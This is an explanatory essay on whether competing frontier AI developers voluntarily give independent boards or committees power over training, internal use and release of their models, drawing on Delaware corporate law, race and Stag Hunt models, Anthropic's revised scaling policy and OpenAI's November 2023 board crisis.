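# Do competing AI companies voluntarily divide control over their systems?

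## What does it mean to divide control inside an AI company?

A frontier developer is a company that trains AI models at or near the highest current level of capability. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and xAI are the best-known American examples. Their decisions about these models can affect people who have no ownership or vote in the company. Some of these companies have set up boards, trusts or committees that formally limit what their leaders may do with an AI system. The power of such a body depends on which decisions it covers and on details of company law.

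### The decisions at stake

A model acquires its abilities in a training run, which takes weeks or months of computation. Someone has to approve the run, and someone has to decide whether to continue it if tests during training reveal a dangerous capability.

The company can then use the model internally before any customer sees it, for instance to write software or help build the next model. Researchers call this internal deployment. *AI Behind Closed Doors* (2025), a primer on the subject, predicts that the most advanced systems will run first inside the companies that develop them. Outside rules cover this stage poorly because, according to *Internal Deployment Gaps in AI Regulation* (2026), legal duties apply mainly when a company releases a system to others. The same paper warns that no single checkpoint captures the risk from an internal system that can call on other AI systems, change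 the code they depend on and launch new training runs.

Release is the decision outsiders notice, and it is rarely a simple yes or no. *How to design an AI ethics board* (Schuett, Reuel and Carlier, 2023) describes several options. A company can let anyone download the model, offer it only through an online interface that lets the company screen customers, or release a smaller version first and watch for misuse.

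Another decision is who can use versions of a model without the usual safeguards. A company may reserve these for its own staff, testers or chosen customers. Finally, someone sets the instructions that the model follows, including whose requests it obeys and what it refuses. These last two decisions matter partly because insiders could misuse them to gain power. A body that has a say in one of the five decisions may have no say in the others.

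### Who can make them

Many large American companies incorporate in Delaware, whose law determines who has authority by default. Under the Delaware Code's *Directors and Officers*, a board of directors manages the company's business or directs those who do. The board usually picks the chief executive, who runs the company from day to day. Shareholders elect the directors, and the holders of a majority of the votes can ordinarily remove them with or without cause. The board can also delegate most of its powers to a committee, but only directors can serve on it. A committee is independent if its members are not executives and have no material ties to the company.

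A company's charter, its founding legal document, can change these defaults. It can give one class of shares the right to elect certain directors, and then only the holders of that class can remove those directors without cause. A trust, a group of trustees who hold such shares for a stated purpose, can choose part of a board this way. The charter can also assign some of the board's powers to other people. A nonprofit parent is a charity that controls the company through shares or charter rights.

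An internal audit unit checks whether the company's own controls work and reports directly to the board, not to the managers it checks. It does not block anything itself. But many directors work part-time and depend on management for information, as Schuett and colleagues point out, so they need an independent ally inside the company.

Investors have long used board seats and vetoes to protect themselves. *Novel Corporate Governance Structures* (Fan and Nguyen, 2025) describes how venture capital firms that buy into a start-up typically take seats on its board. Their preferred shares also often carry a veto over significant corporate actions. Founders routinely grant investors vetoes when funding depends on it, but it is unusual for them to grant one for the benefit of people who have invested nothing.

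A public benefit corporation is a for-profit company whose directors must balance the shareholders' financial interests, the interests of people its conduct materially affects, and a public benefit named in its charter. Delaware introduced the form in 2013, and the law firm Weil's *Delaware Public Benefit Corporations* counts nearly two dozen that trade on public markets or plan to.

A super-voting share gives its holder far more voting power than economic stake. The holders are typically founders and managers, according to *Supervoters and Stocks*, a guide from FINRA, the body that oversees US brokers. If a founder's shares carry ten votes each and all others carry one, the founder can outvote everyone else combined with just over 9% of the shares.

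*The Governance of Dual-Class Firms* (Adams and Ferreira, 2026) found that the proportion of US companies going public with super-voting shares, which give some shareholders more votes per share than others, rose from about 10% in 2000 to about 35% in 2025, with the recent increase concentrated in founder-led technology firms. Once this voting structure is in the charter, nobody can undo it without the controlling holder's consent.

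### Managing a decision and controlling it

The economists Fama and Jensen (1983), in *Separation of Ownership and Control*, split the decision process of any organization into four steps: proposing a course of action (initiation), choosing which proposals go ahead (ratification), carrying them out (implementation), and measuring and rewarding the performance of the people responsible (monitoring). They call initiation and implementation "decision management", and ratification and monitoring "decision control". In a training run, the research team that plans the run and operates the machines handles decision management, while decision control belongs to whoever can reject the plan and whoever checks that the team followed it.

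Fama and Jensen base their argument for separating the two on who bears the losses from bad decisions. A shopkeeper bears her own losses, so letting her approve her own plans does little harm. A manager who spends other people's money bears only a small part of the loss and may choose what suits him. Contracts cannot prevent this cheaply. Fama and Jensen therefore expected that, where managers do not bear a major share of the financial consequences, the organizations that survive competition will be those that keep approval and monitoring away from the people who propose and execute decisions.

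They found this pattern in large corporations, professional partnerships, mutual insurers and savings banks, and nonprofits. Each has some form of board at the top that can hire, fire and pay the senior managers and can ratify and monitor important decisions. The exception they knew of was the Roman Catholic Church, where parish councils are "only advisory" and the clergy controls the money. They argued that vows and lifelong careers partly substitute for outside control there by tying the clergy's interests to the Church's survival.

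Fama and Jensen accepted boards on which the company's own managers have the most influence, since managers know the business best and the threat of a takeover keeps such boards in check. An outsider who thinks a company is badly run can buy its shares and replace the board. A founder with a majority of the votes can block any such takeover, so the board's objections have less force. Even so, Adams and Ferreira found no evidence that chief executives of companies whose shares carry unequal votes stay in office longer than others, and they consider the research on how such shares affect a company's value inconclusive.

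This reasoning applies only partly to AI. The leaders of a frontier developer would not suffer all the harm if a model helped someone attack a hospital's computers, which is a reason to have somebody else approve the model's release. But Fama and Jensen were explaining how organizations protect investors and donors, who can withhold their money if the controls look weak. Strangers whom a model might harm do not have that option. A board could work as Fama and Jensen described and still approve a dangerous release because it expects a profit.

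### Control, restraint and disclosure

Control inside an AI company is divided when a decision about an AI system needs the consent of a body that the company's leaders do not command, or when such a body can block the decision.

Self-restraint means that a company's leaders delay or forgo something when nobody else could have made them do so. It may be sincere and expensive, and it may do more good than a weak committee would, but the same leaders can reverse it the following week.

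Transparency is different from divided control. California's frontier AI law, *SB 53* (2025), requires developers to publish a framework describing how they assess and reduce catastrophic risks and how they govern the internal use of their models, as the law firm Latham & Watkins explains in *California Assumes Role as Lead US Regulator of AI*. Brookings' *What is California's AI safety law* calls this approach "structured transparency". Readers of such a framework learn who decides, but they do not gain a say in the decisions. Publication can lead journalists, staff or shareholders to put pressure on a company, and that may work, but unlike a veto, it leaves the company free to refuse.

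Public benefit status widens what directors may consider but leaves the decisions to them, so it doesn't divide control either. Under the Delaware Code's *Public Benefit Corporations*, directors owe no duty to the people the public benefit is meant to help. Only shareholders can sue to enforce the directors' duty to balance competing interests, and they need at least 2% of the shares or, in a listed company, shares worth $2 million if that is less. In an unlisted company worth $500 billion, 2% is worth about $10 billion.

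The first Delaware ruling on these directors' duties, on July 29, 2026, confirmed that they have wide discretion. *Delaware Court of Chancery Issues First Decision Addressing Public Benefit Corporations* (Simmerman, Greecher and Griffin-Stanco, 2026) reports that the court dismissed claims against directors who had approved a financing that could take two existing investors from about 25% of the company to nearly 85%. Such a decision stands if the directors were informed and disinterested and if someone of sound judgment might have approved it. Directors can therefore put safety ahead of profit with little legal risk, but the same rule usually lets them do the reverse. A company can also give up its public benefit status without much difficulty. *Court Holds Revlon Duties Don't Apply to PBC in Change-of-Control Transaction* (2026), by the law firm Cooley, notes that converting has not required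 a supermajority of shareholders since 2020.

### Four tests and four degrees of voluntariness

Whether a body divides control depends on who appoints and removes its members, what information it receives, what it can block, and who can change or abolish it.

Appointment and removal come first because people who can lose their seats over a vote have a reason to vote differently. Schuett and colleagues think a board is more independent if it picks its own future members. They would allow removal only by a special majority and for a special reason, never for a member's view on a substantive question.

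A board may struggle to get the information it needs. Managers may withhold bad news, delay it, or bury it in a long document, sometimes unintentionally. The law does not force directors to investigate further, since the Delaware Code protects those who rely in good faith on what the company's officers tell them. A board can therefore act properly and still approve a release because of an overly optimistic report.

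A body's power to block a release depends largely on what happens when it does nothing. If a release needs a committee's consent, the model stays unreleased until the committee approves it, but if the committee can only step in to stop a release, the model goes out by default. A committee that cannot call its own meetings, or needs a very large majority to act, will often do nothing. Even a firm legal veto has limits. A company can sign a contract that makes an outside board's decisions binding, but a rich company might prefer to ignore them and pay, since the worst legal consequence, as Schuett and colleagues observe, is liability for breach of contract.

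Whether a body can be abolished is the test of divided control that is easiest to forget while everyone is getting along. Senior managers or the board of directors can disband an internal body whenever they like. They can also withhold its funding, which is why Schuett and colleagues prefer indirect funding, such as a trust that the company pays into several years ahead.

A separate scale measures how freely a company accepted the arrangement, regardless of how strong the resulting body is. The company may have acted unprompted, under threat or after a scandal, in a negotiation with an authority, or because the law required it. Fan and Nguyen, for instance, propose amending corporate law to require a board-level safety committee at AI start-ups. Such a committee might be powerful, but we couldn't learn from it whether companies divide control voluntarily. Placing a case on the scale takes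 some judgment. A company that sets up a committee while legislators are debating a bill has not acted unprompted, even though nobody ordered it to.

### A hard case

Suppose a chief executive sets up a safety committee of respected outsiders. She appoints the members and can dismiss them. They see everything, including training plans, test results, and incident reports, but they can only advise.

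The committee passes the information test but fails the other three, so control remains undivided. The committee could still matter a good deal, because the chief executive may listen to it, and if she does not, its members can object in public or resign. Schuett and colleagues recount that nine of the eleven members of an ethics board at Axon, which makes tasers, resigned in 2022 after the company announced plans for taser-equipped drones in schools without consulting the board. But a member can resign only once, and a replacement may be more accommodating.

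If the members chose their own successors and the chief executive could not dismiss them, their advice would probably be franker. But she could still ignore it, so the change would not affect who controls a release.

If the only change to the original committee were that no model could be released without its consent, the chief executive would still control it, as she controls any body whose members she can replace at will. The members' first refusal would cause a delay and perhaps a public quarrel, but she could then dismiss those who refused, appoint others and ask again.

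Even if the committee has both the veto and secure seats, she can still get around it in one way, by dissolving it, which takes only a memo if that is how she created it. Control over releases becomes divided when she can't dissolve the committee either, for example because the company's charter sets out its powers and she lacks the votes to amend the charter. If her super-voting shares carry a majority of the votes, she can elect directors who will propose the amendment and then pass it herself, unless the charter gives someone else a say in amendments.

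Under Delaware law, a company can more simply make the outsiders directors and have the board delegate its authority over releases to them as a committee. The chief executive then needs their consent. But the full board can ordinarily revoke that authority, so whether control is divided depends on who elects the board.

If the strongest of these committees didn't get the information, it would still have a legal veto, but the veto would be of little use because members tend to approve what they have no reason to doubt. Even with full information, that committee controls only releases. The chief executive could still train a larger model, run it inside the company, give her staff an unrestricted copy and rewrite the model's instructions without asking anyone.

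## Why would competition discourage it, and why might a firm do it anyway?

A committee with a real veto over releases will sometimes use it, and the company will then sell its model later than it wanted to. Pessimists about divided control start from this premise and add four more. Delay hurts a company more when its rivals are close behind. The company bears only part of the harm if its model causes an accident, so it gains less from caution than society does. Investors and employees who own shares push against delay. Companies that accept delays lose ground to those that refuse. If all five premises hold, few competing developers will give anyone a veto, and those that do will either revoke it or fall behind.

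### How often a veto would matter

Caution costs money no matter who insists on it. According to *The Role of Cooperation in Responsible AI Development* (Askell, Brundage and Hadfield, 2019), a responsible developer has to pay for better data, more testing, and research into how the system might affect society. It may also have to limit the product, as a carmaker does by capping the speed of a self-driving car, or give up a lucrative product altogether, such as a facial recognition system that threatens civil liberties.

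A chief executive who would have accepted these costs anyway loses little by giving a committee a veto, because it changes the outcome only when the committee wants to wait and she doesn't. Such disagreements may be rare, especially if managers fix problems earlier because they know the committee will ask about them. But disagreements are most likely when a release is worth a lot of money and a delay is therefore most expensive.

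How far safeguards set a company back also depends on how demanding they are. Anthropic's safety framework, the Responsible Scaling Policy, was built around stricter safeguards for more dangerous capabilities. In May 2025 the company activated a set meant mainly to stop people with modest resources from making chemical or biological weapons. Anthropic (2026), announcing the third version of the policy, reports that it managed this alone and at reasonable cost. It doubts that it could do the same at higher levels, and notes that the research institute RAND considers protection against the most capable hacking organizations "currently not possible". A company has reasons to exaggerate how hard the next step is, but this account fits a moderate version of the premise, in which ordinary safeguards cause tolerable delays and the most demanding ones could hold a company up for a long time.

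### What close rivals do to safety

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) presents a simple mathematical model of a race to develop the first powerful AI. Each team has a capability, c, drawn at random between 0 and a maximum, μ. Each team then chooses a level of safety, s, from 0 (no precautions) to 1 (complete safety). Its score is c − s, so precautions slow it down, and the team with the highest score wins. The winner's system works with probability s and causes a disaster with probability 1 − s.

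A team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0, and another team's success at 1 − e, where e measures the "enmity" between teams. At e = 0 a team doesn't care who wins, and at e = 1 losing is as bad as a disaster. Armstrong and colleagues look for the Nash equilibrium, a set of choices in which no team can gain by changing only its own.

Suppose that nobody knows how capable any team is, including their own. A team that lowers its safety s by a small amount ε raises its chance of winning by ε/μ, and winning instead of losing is worth s·e to it, where e is the enmity between teams. But it also adds a risk of disaster in the cases where it would have won anyway, which lowers its expected payoff by ε/n when there are n teams. Each team therefore chooses s = μ/(en), or full safety if μ is at least en. With two teams, e = 1 and μ = 1, each chooses s = 0.5, and the race ends in disaster half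 the time. With five teams, the risk is 80%. Halving the enmity removes the risk from the two-team race and lowers it to 60% in the five-team race.

If all capabilities are public, the most capable team always wins, but it cuts corners on safety when it can see a rival close behind. Its safety equals its lead over the runner-up divided by e, up to a maximum of 1. At e = 1, a lead of 0.8 leaves a 20% risk of disaster, and a lead of 0.2 leaves an 80% risk.

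More information therefore usually makes the race more dangerous. In the two-team example, the risk rises from 50% to about 67% when capabilities become public. Adding teams usually increases the danger too, but it makes the outcome safer if each team knows only its own capability and capability matters enough compared with risk-taking. Only weak teams cut corners in that case, and a weak team is unlikely to beat many others.

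In the model, the race has a single finish line, and reaching it first brings a large advantage. Askell and colleagues question both assumptions. AI development may be a perpetual race in which companies compete to stay ahead. The first company to reach the market may secure scarce staff and hardware, along with customers who find it expensive to switch. But latecomers can copy the leader's research, learn what customers want, and wait until the rules are clearer, and some studies find that these advantages often outweigh the leader's. If that is true of AI, a delay of a few weeks might do a company little harm. Askell and colleagues say their own analysis covers the more pessimistic scenarios, in which being first is at least moderately valuable.

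They also ask why drug companies, which gain a lot from reaching the market early, don't race to the bottom on safety. They think the most plausible answer is that regulation, liability, and customers make drug companies pay for more of the harm they cause.

### Who pays for an accident

An AI company that causes an accident may lose customers and its good reputation, and may have to pay fines or damages. Economists who study product safety expect such losses to make companies careful, provided buyers can tell safe products from unsafe ones. Askell and colleagues think this incentive works badly for AI. Buyers can't inspect a complex model, just as they can't inspect aviation software, and even the developer may not be able to predict how the model will fail.

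The victims may not be customers. In 2018, Volkswagen recalled more than 8,000 vehicles over a possible brake fault, which endangered pedestrians and other drivers as well as the people who had bought the cars. A company also can't pay out more than it has, so once an accident is large enough to use up everything it owns, a worse one costs it nothing extra.

Fines do little to close this gap. In *AI companies are testing the limits of their own safety commitments*, Gallagher compares the maximum penalty under California's SB 53, $1 million per violation, with OpenAI's valuation of $730 billion.

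The premise that companies bear only part of the harm is the best supported of the five, but that doesn't mean they ignore the rest. Askell and colleagues treat companies as if they cared only about profit in order to examine a worst case, though they don't find this plausible. People who run or work at AI companies often care about how their products affect others, and such motives rarely favor recklessness.

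Competition may offer some protection because it disciplines managers. In *Does Corporate Governance Matter in Competitive Industries?*, Giroud and Mueller (2010) studied 30 state laws that made hostile takeovers harder. After these laws passed, companies in industries with little competition performed worse, and their wages and overheads rose. In competitive industries, they found no significant effect. Competition apparently kept managers there from slacking, even when it became harder for investors to remove them.

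Giroud and Mueller measured waste, which competition discourages because it hurts the company that tolerates it. But a company that skips a safety test to save time loses sales only if its customers notice and mind. If the danger is to strangers, competition rewards the saving. The pressure that keeps managers frugal can also push them to release a model too early, so frontier developers may still need a powerful board even though they compete hard.

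### Investors, staff and suppliers

The economists Oliver Hart and Luigi Zingales use the term "amoral drift" for the tendency of listed companies to shed their social commitments. A bidder may offer a high price for a responsible company because he plans to run it less responsibly and earn more. Each small shareholder knows that her own decision won't determine the outcome, so she doesn't feel responsible for it and sells. Directors who want to remain in charge expect such bids and adopt the more profitable strategy themselves. Many directors also believe, wrongly according to Hart and Zingales, that the law requires them to do so.

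*Amoral Drift in AI Corporate Governance* (2025), a chapter in the *Harvard Law Review*, applies the idea to OpenAI and Anthropic. When the chapter appeared, neither company had many small shareholders, and both had taken steps to shield their boards from investors. The chapter argues that a greater danger than investors comes from "superstakeholders", the employees and suppliers who hold a large stake in future profits and whom the company can't do without. An investor who dislikes a delay can complain or try to sell his shares, but engineers can resign together and a cloud provider can cut off the company's computing power.

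Start-ups pay people in shares because they have little cash. An employee on a fixed salary has reason to prefer a steady company, since she could lose her job if a risk fails, but shares give her part of the gains if it succeeds. In February 2024, a sale of employees' shares valued OpenAI at $80 billion, up from $29 billion a year earlier. The chapter's main example is from November 2023, when OpenAI's board dismissed its chief executive, Sam Altman, then reinstated him within days after most of the staff threatened to leave for Microsoft.

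The paper acknowledges that its explanation of why the staff did this is speculative. Employees may have wanted to protect the value of their shares, but they may also have trusted Altman more than the board. Even employees without shares can have reason to prefer a quick release. Margaret Mitchell, a researcher who had worked at Microsoft and Google, told a US Senate committee in 2024 that promotions and raises push staff to release new products (Miller, 2024, *We follow safety commitments, say US AI players. But is self-regulation enough?*). Helen Toner, who was on OpenAI's board when it dismissed Altman, told the senators that the experience had taught her "how fragile internal guardrails are when money is on the line".

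Companies could try to change financial incentives. *Amoral Drift* considers shares that employees receive only if the company meets safety goals, and bonds that the company need not repay if it keeps to its social mission. The share scheme would have to define and measure safety, and a payout after three years can't reflect a danger that appears after ten. Someone whom management can't pressure would also have to judge whether the goals were met, so the company would already need an independent body. The bonds need buyers who care more about the mission than the return, and there may not be enough of them.

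Investors have been more flexible about control than the pessimistic argument implies. According to Governance Intelligence's *OpenAI, Anthropic and the governance risks of 'self-appointed mission guardians'* (2026), the legal scholars Jesse Fried and Idan Reiter warn that investors in OpenAI and Anthropic supply the capital but don't have the final say over how managers balance profit against other aims. Yet Google and Amazon have put very large sums into Anthropic, where a trust with no financial stake in the company elects part of the board. Investors will evidently accept some loss of control if they expect high enough returns, though they may be less patient once a board has cost them money.

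### Do cautious companies lose ground?

Anthropic made this argument about itself in February 2026, when it dropped an implied commitment to pause development if it couldn't keep the risks of its models acceptably low. Its new *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) attributes the change to a "collective action problem", in which each company does what is best for itself and the result is worse for all. Anthropic warns that if one developer paused and others went ahead, "the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace". According to Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development*, the chief executives of Anthropic and Google DeepMind had both recently suggested that no AI company could slow down alone without regulators' involvement.

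The pause commitment was a form of self-restraint. Williams and Freund point out in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* that it was always weaker than many people thought, because a footnote allowed Anthropic to relax its safeguards if competitors did not have similar ones. Anthropic kept its existing safeguards, but it now plans to adopt some stronger ones only if other companies do so or if it has a clear lead, the two situations in which waiting would do little to weaken its competitive position.

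The old policy also required Anthropic to introduce costly safeguards, or even stop, once it declared that a model had a certain dangerous capability. Gallagher quotes Holden Karnofsky, who led the work on the new version, as saying that this created "an enormous amount of pressure to declare our systems lack relevant capabilities". Karnofsky doesn't believe that Anthropic gave in. A committee with a veto would face the same difficulty, because managers who expect it to stop a release have a reason to be selective about what they tell it.

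None of this proves that cautious companies lose. Anthropic wrote that the situation it feared had not yet arisen, so it was making a forecast, and one that suited its commercial interests. There is also some evidence against that forecast, since Anthropic reports that OpenAI and Google DeepMind adopted broadly similar policies within a few months of its first one in 2023. However, each company could rewrite its own policy whenever it wished.

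The race model can help test Anthropic's claim. Armstrong and colleagues did not include a body with a veto, but one can be added by holding the leading team at full safety. Suppose capabilities are public, e = 1, and the leader is 0.2 ahead of the second team. Without the veto, the leader wins and the risk of disaster is 80%. With the veto, the company that accepted it loses to the second team. The leader is moving so slowly that the second team can win while keeping its own safety just below 0.8, which reduces the risk to about 20%.

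If a third team is 0.1 behind the second, the second team still wins, but it has to stay ahead of the third, so its safety drops to 0.1 and the risk rises to 90%. That is worse than if the leader had never accepted the veto. So whether a lone cautious leader makes the world safer depends on how close together the companies behind it are. Anthropic's argument is strongest if several less careful developers are close together.

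### A rule for one company

The premises fit into a simple rule. A company gains by giving a body a veto over its releases if

t + d·F > q·p·V

The left side shows the benefits. The company gains trust, worth t, from customers, staff, and others it deals with. The veto also lowers the probability of an accident by d, and the company itself would lose F in an accident. The right side shows the expected cost. The body delays a share q of releases, and each delay has a probability p of losing the company a lead worth V.

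As an example with invented numbers, let t = 5, d = 0.03, F = 60, q = 0.25, p = 0.4 and V = 100. The benefit is 5 + 0.03 × 60 = 6.8 and the cost is 0.25 × 0.4 × 100 = 10, so the company refuses. It would accept if p fell below about 0.27, or if the law raised F, the company's loss in an accident, above about 167.

Suppose an accident would cost society 600, including the company's 60. The benefit is then 5 + 0.03 × 600 = 23, and the company's refusal leaves society worse off. The net benefit to society could be larger or smaller than these figures imply. A rival usually gains the lead that the company loses, so society loses less than the company's 10. But if a less careful rival releases its model first, the probability of an accident somewhere falls by less than 0.03.

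The rule also treats the company as a single decision-maker, but the leaders who decide whether to create the body would have to obey it themselves, and they may value their authority for its own sake. This makes refusal more likely than the numbers alone imply.

### When the rival's decision matters

Askell and colleagues describe the problem as a game between two companies. Each can cooperate by developing AI responsibly or defect by cutting corners. Cooperation becomes more attractive to a company when:

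- it is more confident that the other will cooperate;
- both gain more from cooperating together;
- it loses less if it cooperates alone;
- it gains less by exploiting the other's caution;
- both suffer more if neither cooperates.

In the invented example, a company that accepts a veto while its rival has none is worse off by 3.2. Suppose p falls from 0.4 to 0.1 when the rival has also accepted a veto, because the rival will often be waiting too. The loss then falls to 2.5, and the company is 4.3 better off with the veto than without it. Under these assumptions, each company accepts a veto if, and only if, the other does.

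Game theorists call this a Stag Hunt, after hunters who can catch a stag only by working together but will each chase a hare if they doubt the others. Nobody has to force the companies to cooperate, but each needs to be confident enough that the other will. With these numbers, a company should accept the veto if it thinks the chance that its rival will accept it too is above about 43%.

If p stays at 0.4 whatever the rival does, each company is better off refusing to adopt a veto. But if the lead one company loses passes to the other, each gains 10 on average from its rival's delays, which offsets what it loses from its own. Both would then be 6.8 better off if both had vetoes. This is a Prisoner's Dilemma, and mutual confidence won't solve it, because a company that is certain its rival will be cautious still does better by refusing. So neither will adopt a veto unless someone enforces the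 arrangement.

The rival's committee has to hold back similar models at about the same time for p to fall. Two committees with different standards might delay different releases, which would leave each company as exposed as before. A third developer without a committee could overtake both. Williams and Freund count twelve companies that have published safety frameworks, so an arrangement between two of them probably wouldn't lower p by much. The developers' situation is likely to resemble a Stag Hunt only if most of the leading developers take part.

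Releasing one model after another should help companies cooperate, because each can respond if a rival abandons its committee. Askell and colleagues think cooperation is generally easier in such repeated games, though less so if progress is so fast that a single system could decide the contest.

Rivals also need to know what they are responding to. Askell and colleagues argue that companies can build trust by being open about their intentions and actions, whereas in the race model openness usually adds to the danger. The two results concern openness about different things. A company that learns how capable its close rival is may decide to hurry, but one that learns a committee can stop the rival's release has more reason to wait. Release dates are public, but it is much harder for an outsider to find out whether anyone at the rival could have stopped the release.

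In 2018, OpenAI tried to lower the stakes of competition on its own. It promised that if a safety-conscious project came close to building artificial general intelligence first, OpenAI would stop competing with that project and start assisting it. OpenAI would presumably have decided for itself whether a rival's project qualified, so its rivals had little reason to rely on the promise.

### Why a company might do it anyway

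A company that wants the trust a veto brings without the delays can set up a committee that looks independent but has no power. Such a committee delays nothing and prevents no accidents, so q and d are both zero, but the company still gains the trust if outsiders can't tell the difference. In the invented example, this is worth 5, compared with 4.3 for a real veto when the rival has one too. To prefer the real committee, the company must expect it to earn at least 0.7 more trust than the powerless one. If the rival has no veto, the difference must be more than 8.2. The reasons to set up a committee therefore favor giving it real power only if someone checks whether it has any.

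**Credible commitment.** North and Weingast (1989), in *Constitutions and Commitment*, studied how England's kings became able to borrow. Before the revolution of 1688, the Crown sometimes failed to repay its lenders, who had no good way to force it to. Afterward, Parliament controlled taxation and the king could no longer change the terms of a loan alone. The king became a safer borrower by giving up the power to break his promises, and the government's debt grew from about £1 million in 1688 to nearly £17 million in 1697. England was also at war for most of those years and badly needed money, so the constitutional change can't explain all of the increase.

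A frontier developer might bind itself for a similar reason. Cautious engineers might join a company whose leaders can't overrule its safety committee, and a rival might agree to wait if it knew the company would have to wait too. Of the reasons to divide control, this one gives the clearest grounds to expect a body that can really block decisions, since a committee that the chief executive can dismiss doesn't make her promises more credible. But we can't infer from it which decisions the body will control. The king bound himself to people whose money he wanted, and a company may likewise give firm guarantees about a customer's data or prices and none about dangerous capabilities.

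**Dividing control might win the trust of buyers who can't easily judge quality.** Hansmann (1980), in *The Role of Nonprofit Enterprise*, asked why nonprofits survive in some industries. A donor who pays for food relief abroad can't easily check whether the food arrives. A nonprofit can't pay out its profits to the people who control it, so they have less to gain by cheating the donor. Buyers of AI can't easily judge a model's safety either, and might prefer a company whose controllers don't profit from its sales.

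But a frontier developer needs investors and pays its staff in shares, so many powerful people around a nonprofit board would still want profits. A buyer who can't judge a model also probably can't judge a company's charter, and may be satisfied with the word "nonprofit" or a list of distinguished trustees. Large customers such as governments and banks could hire lawyers to read the documents, but they would mostly look for protection against harm to themselves. If firms divide control for this reason, we should expect boards that appear independent but have real power only where well-informed buyers insist on it.

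**Forestalling regulation.** Organizing to demand a law takes time and money. Maxwell, Lyon and Hackett (2000) show in *Self-Regulation and Social Welfare* that companies can therefore head off regulation by voluntarily improving their behavior just enough that their critics decide a campaign isn't worth the trouble. The economists tested the idea on toxic chemicals in the United States, using membership in conservation groups as a measure of the threat of regulation, and found that companies cut their releases when the threat grew.

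So the threat of a law can produce real improvements. But a committee's independence is harder to measure than toxic releases, and legislators may notice that a committee exists without learning what it can block. A company that wants to avoid a law has reason to offer only what will satisfy them, and to lose interest once the threat has passed. Askell and colleagues note that the results of self-regulation vary widely, and suggest that it may need the backing of a regulator that can impose penalties. The nuclear industry had that backing, but the chemical industry's own program did not. If a company divides control to forestall regulation, we should therefore expect an arrangement that looks good to legislators but has real power only if they ask about it.

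Companies sometimes adopt voluntary practices to prepare the way for a law rather than to prevent one. In *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, Karnofsky writes that he hoped such practices would become a "floor" for regulation if there was enough political will. But David Evan Harris, a former Meta employee who helped draft AI bills in California, told senators that the industry works behind the scenes to weaken or kill bills it doesn't like, according to Miller. Companies with either aim may set up the same committee, but they should behave differently when a bill would give that committee's powers the force of law.

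**Directors' liability.** Directors of a Delaware company can be personally liable if they fail to oversee it. Under the standard from the *Caremark* case, according to a legal article on Mondaq, they must make a good-faith effort to set up a reasonable board-level system for reporting and monitoring. Courts hold them liable only for a "sustained or systematic failure", such as having no system or consciously ignoring the one they have.

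This gives directors a reason to make sure reports about dangerous models reach them. A safety committee that meets regularly and keeps minutes would help protect them from liability, and it might learn things the board would otherwise have missed. But the rule doesn't require anyone to have a veto. A committee that only receives reports may satisfy a court as well as one that can stop a release, so liability is likely to improve the board's information without giving anyone new power to block releases.

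**Founders may want protection from investors** who could one day force them to abandon the company's mission. Hart and Zingales describe several defenses, such as writing the mission into the charter, issuing super-voting shares, or giving control to a board like that of a charitable foundation. Each takes power from ordinary shareholders and gives it to the board or a controlling owner.

These defenses can have legal force, but they protect against investors. A founder with super-voting shares is safe from investors and answers to nobody. In a law lecture, Gadinis (2026) says of such structures that "Form widens the freedom to choose." The structures don't determine whether the people in charge will use that freedom for safety.

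A foundation-style board is a less predictable defense against investors than super-voting shares. Its members need secure seats and the power to overrule people with money at stake. A founder who gives them both may find that they can overrule her too, in which case she has divided control, perhaps without intending to. Whether the board can use its power against her depends partly on whether her employees and the company that supplies her computers will accept its decision.

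## What happened to the independent board at OpenAI?

OpenAI is the best-known frontier developer whose founders gave an independent board the power to overrule them. In November 2023 the board used that power to fire the chief executive, Sam Altman. Within five days he had his job back, and three of the four directors who had voted against him had left the board. OpenAI later gave a smaller body, a safety committee, the authority to stop a model's release, and two US states have made that authority harder to take away.

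### The board's powers over the company

OpenAI began in 2015 as a nonprofit research laboratory. It needed far more money for computers and staff than donors would give, so in 2019 it created a for-profit subsidiary that could take investment. The nonprofit's board controlled the subsidiary through a management company the nonprofit owned. Investors could earn profits up to a cap but could not elect directors. Even Microsoft, by far the largest investor, had no seat on the board.

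The directors owed their duty to OpenAI's mission, not to the investors. The mission is to ensure that artificial general intelligence benefits all of humanity. OpenAI defines artificial general intelligence as highly autonomous systems that outperform people at most economically valuable work. OpenAI chose to divide control this way without a demand from any authority or a prior scandal.

The board had strong formal powers. Its directors chose new directors, and a majority could remove a colleague. The board could dismiss the chief executive or forbid the subsidiary to release a model, and no investor or manager had the authority to abolish the board.

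The board was poorly informed. DailyAI's *OpenAI board forms Safety and Security Committee* (2024) reports that Helen Toner, one of the directors, later said the board learned from Twitter that OpenAI had released ChatGPT. She also accused Altman of giving the board inaccurate information about the company's safety processes. Directors who hear about a release afterward cannot stop it, though they can still punish the chief executive for it.

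Three directors left during 2023 and the board did not replace them. Of the six who remained, three worked at OpenAI: Altman, the president and chairman Greg Brockman, and the chief scientist Ilya Sutskever. The other three were Toner, a policy researcher at Georgetown University, Adam D'Angelo, who ran the question-and-answer site Quora, and Tasha McCauley, a technology entrepreneur. Dismissing Altman took four votes, so these three needed the vote of a director who worked at OpenAI.

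### Five days in November 2023

On Friday, November 17, Sutskever and the three outsiders dismissed Altman and removed Brockman as chairman. They announced that Altman had not been "consistently candid in his communications with the board" and that this had hindered the board's work, but they gave no examples. Microsoft heard about the decision only minutes before the public did. Brockman resigned the same day, and the board made Mira Murati, the chief technology officer, interim chief executive.

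Over the weekend, investors and senior staff pressed the directors to take Altman back. The talks failed on Sunday, and the board replaced Murati with Emmett Shear, the former head of the video site Twitch. A few hours later Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, announced that Altman and Brockman would lead a new AI research group at Microsoft.

On Monday, OpenAI's employees published a letter demanding that the directors reinstate Altman and resign. More than 700 of about 770 employees eventually signed it. They wrote that they might otherwise leave for Microsoft, which had assured them it had jobs for everyone. Sutskever also signed, and publicly expressed regret for his part in the dismissal.

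The directors gave in late on Tuesday. Altman returned as chief executive, and Toner, McCauley and Sutskever left the board, while D'Angelo stayed. Bret Taylor, a former co-chief executive of the software company Salesforce, became chairman, and Larry Summers, a former US Treasury secretary, took the third seat. Altman regained his board seat only in March 2024, after an outside law firm had reviewed his dismissal.

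No court or shareholder vote had overruled the directors, and they could lawfully have kept Shear, but the company would soon have had very few employees. Microsoft supplied OpenAI's computing power and had broad rights to use its models, so the departing staff could have continued much of their work at Microsoft without a nonprofit board overseeing them. Keeping Shear might therefore have protected the mission less than giving in.

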